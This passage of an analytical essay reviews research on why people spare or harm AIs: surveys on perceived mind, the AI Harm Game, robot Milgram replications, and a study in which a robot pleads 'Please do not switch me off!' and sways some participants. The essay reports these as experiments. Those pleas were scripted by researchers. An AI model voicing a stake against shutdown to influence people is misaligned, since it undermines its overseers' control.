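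The 2025 analysis included perceived mind as a predictor. People who saw more mind in current AIs expected more cruelty towards sentient ones. They were also more likely to expect AI welfare to be an important social issue (0.20) and advocacy for AI rights to be necessary (0.18). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that those who recognise minds in AI may expect people to treat AIs as badly as people have treated animals.

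The no-victim account could also explain the low ratings for cruelty and for the need to prevent it. Respondents who can't take an AI's mind seriously may struggle to imagine anyone being cruel to one, even when they are asked to assume that it is sentient.

Another explanation is that some people give high ratings whatever the question. All six forecasts in the survey were positively correlated, including some that seem to describe opposite futures. For example, people who expected more exploitation also tended to expect AI welfare to be more important (a correlation of 0.48). A general habit of giving high ratings would also produce the positive links the researchers found between perceived mind and all six forecasts.

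Perceived mind's separate contribution is also hard to estimate. Its simple correlation with expected cruelty was 0.36, but its coefficient fell to 0.14 once the model included similar beliefs. People who saw more mind in current AIs also tended to see human qualities in machines (r = 0.68) and spirits in technology (r = 0.59), so the regression split a shared association with expected cruelty among three measures of nearly the same outlook.

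Political orientation predicted all six forecasts, with liberals expecting more cruelty and more need for advocacy, but the links were small (0.07 for cruelty and 0.11 for advocacy). Liberals tend to put more weight on preventing harm and on fairness, so this might be weak evidence that general moral concern plays a role, though political orientation is a poor measure of kindness.

The first survey asked what AIs deserve, and the second asked what other people will do to them, but neither asked people how likely they were to mistreat an AI themselves. Both measured perceived mind by averaging ratings of emotions with ratings of abilities such as thinking analytically, which mixes experience with agency. Neither tested whether kindness matters more when people perceive a mind in an AI, so *d*, the coefficient for this interaction, is still unknown.

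## Choices to harm an AI when something is at stake

People can agree in a survey that AIs deserve fairness without giving anything up. Researchers can learn more about restraint from experiments in which people stand to gain by harming an AI, somebody in charge tells them to harm it, or it has treated them unfairly. Many people harm machines in these experiments, but many others refuse when they are free to choose, including people who are almost sure that the machine feels nothing.

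### Five cents a click

Carter Allen, Joshua Lewis and Lucius Caviola designed the AI Harm Game to measure concern for AI through choices instead of opinions. They first described it in *Reluctance to Harm AI* (2025) and later ran a larger version for *Moral Concern for AI*. Caviola, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, explained the larger version in a podcast interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*. It works like this:

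1. Participants chat with a modified version of ChatGPT, so that they can see it responds intelligently. Throughout the study it claims to be conscious and able to suffer.
2. The researchers explain that there are two buttons. If participants choose to harm the AI, it will simulate suffering and receive negative feedback. The researchers add that, according to experts, nobody can rule out that it might really suffer.
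3. In each of three rounds, participants press one of the buttons. Harming the AI earns them an extra five cents, and the AI replies that this really hurts and begs them to stop. Sparing it earns nothing extra, and the AI thanks them.
4. Participants rate the AI's capacity to suffer at the beginning of the study and again at the end.

The researchers had also instructed ChatGPT not to experience real suffering. It is unclear what this could achieve, but participants didn't know about the instruction, so it can't have influenced their choices.

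| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 394, recruited on Prolific | 498, from the US |
| Model | ChatGPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Average number of harmful choices out of 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Share of all choices that were harmful | 60% | 47% |

With samples this large, the gap between 60% and 47% is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in recruitment might explain some of it. Caviola describes the later sample as representative of the US population, and in the AIMS comparison Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI than a representative sample. GPT-4o may also have written more moving pleas. Both models are old, and a newer one that holds a more convincing conversation could make people even more reluctant to harm it.

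The averages don't show how many people refused altogether. An average of 1.4 could mean that 47% of participants harmed the AI every time and the rest never did, or that everyone did it once or twice. Willingness to harm declined in later interactions, so at least some people changed their minds during the game.

Perhaps the pleas put them off. Or they may have pressed the button once to see what would happen and then lost interest. If so, some of the harm had little to do with money, and the first round would overestimate how many people will make an AI beg for five cents.

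A participant who harmed the AI in all three rounds earned only 15 cents extra, and the average participant in the later version gave up 8 cents to spare it. When the researchers repeated the game with larger payments, people were more willing to harm the AI. Caviola did not find this surprising, reasoning that some people might torture a human for a million dollars.

### Selfishness, psychopathy, age and sex

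Participants who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI, while women and older people were more reluctant. The trait results support the prosociality account and agree with the London study in which people higher in Honesty-Humility were fairer to a bot. They also concern behavior closer to cruelty than an unfair split of money.

The link between selfishness and harming the AI seems to arise because more selfish participants give the AI less weight against money, rather than because they care more about five cents. When participants believed that the AI's replies had been written in advance, they were "completely willing to harm" it, as Caviola put it, so unselfish people evidently wanted the five cents too.

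Psychopathy is harder to interpret. In the Japanese study about repairing a housework robot, people higher in psychopathy thought the robot was less capable of pleasure, so they may harm an AI more readily because they see it as less of a victim. Perceptions of the AI had little room to differ here, because most participants rated its capacity to suffer at or very near zero. Still, a small difference near the bottom of the scale could matter when only five cents is at stake.

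The sex difference is in the same direction as in the German survey and the analysis of chat messages, in which men were ruder to chatbots than women were. Its cause is unclear, since men and women might differ in kindness, in how much mind they see in an AI, or in how they want to appear to researchers.

### The same words, written in advance

To test whether people spared the AI because its pleas were unpleasant to read, Caviola and his colleagues told a separate group that they were not interacting with a live AI and that all the replies had been written before the study began. The buttons and the money were the same, but this group, unlike the others, harmed freely.

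He compares the pre-written version to a gamebook in which opening a door means turning to page 70. Something disturbing may happen on that page, but readers don't usually feel it would be wrong to turn to it.

Act aversion alone is also an unlikely explanation, because both groups pressed the same button for the same stated purpose. A dislike of the movement, or of the word "harm", should have held both groups back.

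A wish to look good is harder to rule out. Participants in both groups knew that researchers would see their choices, but harming a live AI after a warning that it might suffer looks worse than choosing which prepared text to read, and participants could avoid looking bad by giving up only 8 cents. However, nobody watched them in person, and this bias tends to be modest in anonymous online answers.

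The researchers also asked participants whether they felt they had interacted with "someone", with the word in quotation marks. People who thought the AI was live agreed much more. Caviola concludes that people hesitate when they feel someone is there responding to what they do, even if they don't think this someone is conscious.

Participants' explanations support him. As he paraphrases them, they usually said that the AI probably couldn't suffer but that hurting it was still wrong, or that they didn't want to be the type of person who would hurt it. The second answer is unusually direct evidence that participants cared about their own character, though people's explanations of their choices can be unreliable, especially flattering ones.

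### A faint doubt can be worth five cents

Most participants saw almost no suffering, yet they refused the money in more than half of the rounds. This looks like strong evidence that perceived mind doesn't fully explain people's restraint, because if perceived suffering were all that restrained them, those who saw none should have taken the money every time.

People who attribute almost no mind to an AI may still refuse a small payment to harm it because they think it might suffer. Suppose a participant, Ben, is offered five cents to harm an AI. He thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI would suffer, and he would pay $10 to spare a being that certainly suffered that much. Sparing the AI is then worth about 0.01 × $10 = 10 cents to him, twice the offer. If someone asked Ben whether AIs can suffer, he would say no or pick a number very close to zero. He would still refuse the five cents, and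 the perceived-mind account would explain why.

The researchers may have encouraged this kind of caution by telling participants that real suffering could not be ruled out. Using pre-written replies doesn't resolve the question either, because it removes both anyone who could respond and anyone who could suffer, so Ben's 1% drops to zero.

A live AI that experts describe as certainly unable to feel would be a better comparison. If people still spared it, the reason would have to be its responsiveness or something about the people themselves. It would also help to look at the choices of participants who rated the AI's capacity to suffer at exactly zero, although someone with a 0.4% doubt might have rounded it down to zero.

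Calum Chace, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that being forced to choose might have changed participants' minds about whether the AI was conscious. Their ratings of its consciousness rose a little by the end, but Caviola calls the change extremely minor. A change that small would poorly explain so many refusals unless it was concentrated in a few people who refused every time.

A belief that the AI can feel is unlikely to be the only cause of people's restraint, since the participants' explanations and their sense of "someone" both suggest other causes. But a sense of someone is close to what many people would call perceiving a mind. When the other host, Will Millership, asked whether the important quality was agency or volition, Caviola answered that it was "something like agency or intelligence". He still expects perceived consciousness to matter in future debates about AI. The game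 is therefore stronger evidence against a theory based on perceived experience alone than against one that includes agency.

General kindness is only one reason for sparing an AI that probably feels nothing, so the prosociality account isn't correct by default. Some participants may have been cautious, like Ben, or concerned about how they would look, and others may have preferred being thanked to getting five cents.

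### What people say and what they do for money

In 2021, 82% of Americans agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would deliberately inflict pain on them. In the Harm Game, people pressed the harm button in about half of the rounds. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the survey question was about sentient AIs, whereas most players thought their AI was not sentient.

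A player who pressed the button could still have honestly answered "very unlikely" to a question about tormenting a chatbot. The game gave her a reason to do it, which she may not have imagined when answering. The researchers also said that the AI would *simulate* suffering, so she might have thought she was being paid to watch a performance. And because they provided the button, she may have thought it was acceptable to press it.

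Ordinary use, where nobody gets paid for cruelty, may be a better comparison. Zeng and colleagues estimated that users mistreated the model in 0.90% of their messages on a site for testing chatbots. Sending a message is very different from pressing a harm button, so the gap between 0.90% and 47% is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that people seldom mistreat chatbots partly because they seldom have a reason to.

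The game can also be used to estimate how much money people would forgo to avoid making the AI beg. If each player had a fixed minimum payment for making it beg, a refusal rate of 53% at five cents would mean that the typical minimum was slightly more than five cents. That is a small amount, but a survey offers no money for choosing to harm an AI.

The amount of money people would require to harm a human in the same way would be a useful benchmark. Sharing games suggest that people in the United States would require more to harm a human than an AI, but this may not be true in Japan, where Karpus and colleagues found that people cooperated about equally with machines and humans.

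### Shocks on an experimenter's orders

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked participants to act as teachers and give a student increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes. The shocks were fake, but the student pretended to be in pain and eventually begged the participant to stop. If the participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue.

Bartneck and colleagues later repeated one of Milgram's experiments with a robot as the student. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports that every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In Milgram's corresponding experiment with a human student, 40% did.

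The gap is hard to explain if the target makes no difference. Participants in both experiments performed the same act under the same kind of pressure, so act aversion can't explain why so many more people refused when the student was human. A disposition not to harm others, whoever they are, should also have led at least a few people to refuse when the student was a robot. The obvious explanation is that people believed the man was in pain, but believed this much less, or not at all, about the robot.

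There are other possible explanations for the difference between the two experiments' results. A human victim can complain to the university, and participants may have assumed that an experimenter wouldn't let them ruin an expensive robot. The experiments also took place decades apart.

People who shocked the robot showed compassion for it and were generally uncomfortable, so they were somewhat reluctant even though they obeyed. The same may be true of another experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, in which all participants obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. Most giggled or laughed as they hit it. This could have been a way to release tension, and Milgram's participants did something similar, but they could also have found the task silly.

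Because everyone gave the maximum shock, we can't tell from the robot version of Milgram's experiment whether kind people were more reluctant than callous ones. This is a ceiling effect, the counterpart of the floor effect in surveys. In the game run by Caviola and his colleagues, nobody told participants to continue, and they refused more than half of the time. Pressure from an authority may overcome whatever reluctance people feel about harming a machine, though a robot receiving shocks and a chatbot typing pleas differ in many other ways.

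### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues studied a milder act, which they did not directly order participants to do. They told 85 people, nearly all students, that the study was testing a new algorithm for Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant spent about ten minutes with the robot, first planning a week of activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot's replies.

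The robot was sociable with about half of the participants. It joked, talked about its birthday and said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it stuck to the task and spoke politely but distantly.

Afterwards, a voice from a loudspeaker told participants they could switch off the robot if they liked. For a random half, the robot then cried out, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of the dark. The other half heard no objection.

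Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not (2%). The sample is small, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

Some people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others said they were curious whether it would continue the conversation, were surprised, or were afraid of doing something wrong. One said that she had the choice. Only the first two reasons show concern for the robot, so the share who left it on, 30%, probably overstates how many people spared it for its own sake.

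The objection also made people who did switch the robot off hesitate for longer, an average of 10.0 seconds compared with 4.7. The effect depended on how the robot had behaved earlier:

| Earlier behaviour | Robot objected | Robot did not object |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Focused on the task | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The researchers had expected people to hesitate most over the sociable robot, since it seemed to have experiences and preferences. They suggest that an emotional plea did not fit the impression people had formed of the machine-like one. If so, the long pauses reflect surprise more than concern. Some people also paused far longer than others, which raised the average. The decision itself is a better measure of restraint, and the robot's earlier sociability did not significantly affect it.

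The perceived-mind account does not easily explain this result. Ten minutes of jokes and personal stories should have made the robot seem to have more of a mind, but they did not detectably protect it, whereas a single protest from the robot did. The protest may have been a stronger sign of mind than the stories. It was also a request, and people often grant requests without considering whether the other party can suffer.

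A robot's protest can also change what switching it off means. Switching off a device is routine and reversible, and almost everyone did it when the robot was silent. Once the robot had objected, pressing the same button went against what looked like a wish. On the no-victim account, people don't hold back, because they see nobody to harm. The objection may have led some people to see a victim, but a minority at most, since 70% still switched the robot off.

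Some of them may have felt that they had little choice. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), participants rated the announcement 2.92 on average. More participants might have left the robot on if they had been told more clearly that they could.

The objection made people with less negative attitudes towards robots hesitate longer, but it had no detectable effect on those with strongly negative attitudes. Similarly, a backstory affected some people more than others in the hammer experiment with Frank, though disliking robots isn't the same as lacking kindness.

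### Paying to punish an unfair algorithm

Participants in the Harm Game had no grievance against the AI. People behave differently towards a machine that has treated them unfairly, according to experiments described in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026). In these experiments, which had more than 6,000 participants, people gave up some of their own money to punish unfair algorithms as often as they did to punish unfair humans.

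This reverses the incentive in the Harm Game, where people had to give up money to spare the AI. People will pay to take money away from an algorithm even though it doesn't suffer from the loss, which contradicts the suggestion that they see no point in attacking something that can't feel. One would expect this if resentment depends on perceived agency rather than experience.

Evidence is mixed on whether punishing an AI satisfies people as much as punishing a human. Dolan reports that a machine's response can strengthen people's sense that justice was done, for instance when it sounds hurt or promises fairer offers. In the Harm Game, by contrast, people became less willing over time to harm an AI that sounded hurt. A display of pain could deter someone who is harming an innocent AI but gratify someone who thinks the AI deserves it.

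Some participants may not have wanted to hurt anything and could have been expressing anger or trying to teach the algorithm to make better offers. Taking money from a program is also very different from making it beg. Even so, the results suggest that a low stated intent to harm AI describes people who haven't been provoked. The results also fit the chat logs, where many insults followed a chatbot's mistakes.

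### Scoring the accounts

The table compares these results with what each explanation predicts. "Fits" means only that the explanation predicts the result. Other explanations often predict it too.

| Result | Prosociality | Perceived mind | No victim | Act aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People refused to harm a live AI in 53% of choices, despite the bonus | Fits | Fits only if faint doubts are enough | Does not fit | Weak fit, because a click isn't violent |
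| People harmed freely when the replies were pre-written | Fits if a script isn't an "other" | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| People harmed more for more money | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| More selfish and psychopathic people harmed more | Fits | Fits only if they see less mind | Fits only if they are less likely to see a victim | Partly fits |
| Everyone gave a robot the maximum shock, but only 40% gave it to a human | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
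| An objection raised the share who left a robot on from 2% to 30% | Fits if the objection makes the robot an "other" | Fits | Fits the 70% who switched it off | Does not fit |
| People paid to punish algorithms as often as humans | Fits, since they treated both alike | Does not fit if "mind" means feeling | Does not fit | No clear prediction |

The row about money doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because they all predict its result. The first two rows are the most informative, because the same researchers changed what people believed about the AI's replies while keeping the payment and the buttons the same.

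The perceived-mind account fits the results well partly because it is flexible. In the switch-off experiment, for example, the analysis didn't include how much mind people saw in the robot, so the result is counted as support for the account without evidence that perceived mind caused people's choices. The prosociality account is similarly flexible about who counts as an "other". It can explain why people spared a live AI and ignored a script, but only by adding that a machine has to respond to people before their kindness extends to it.
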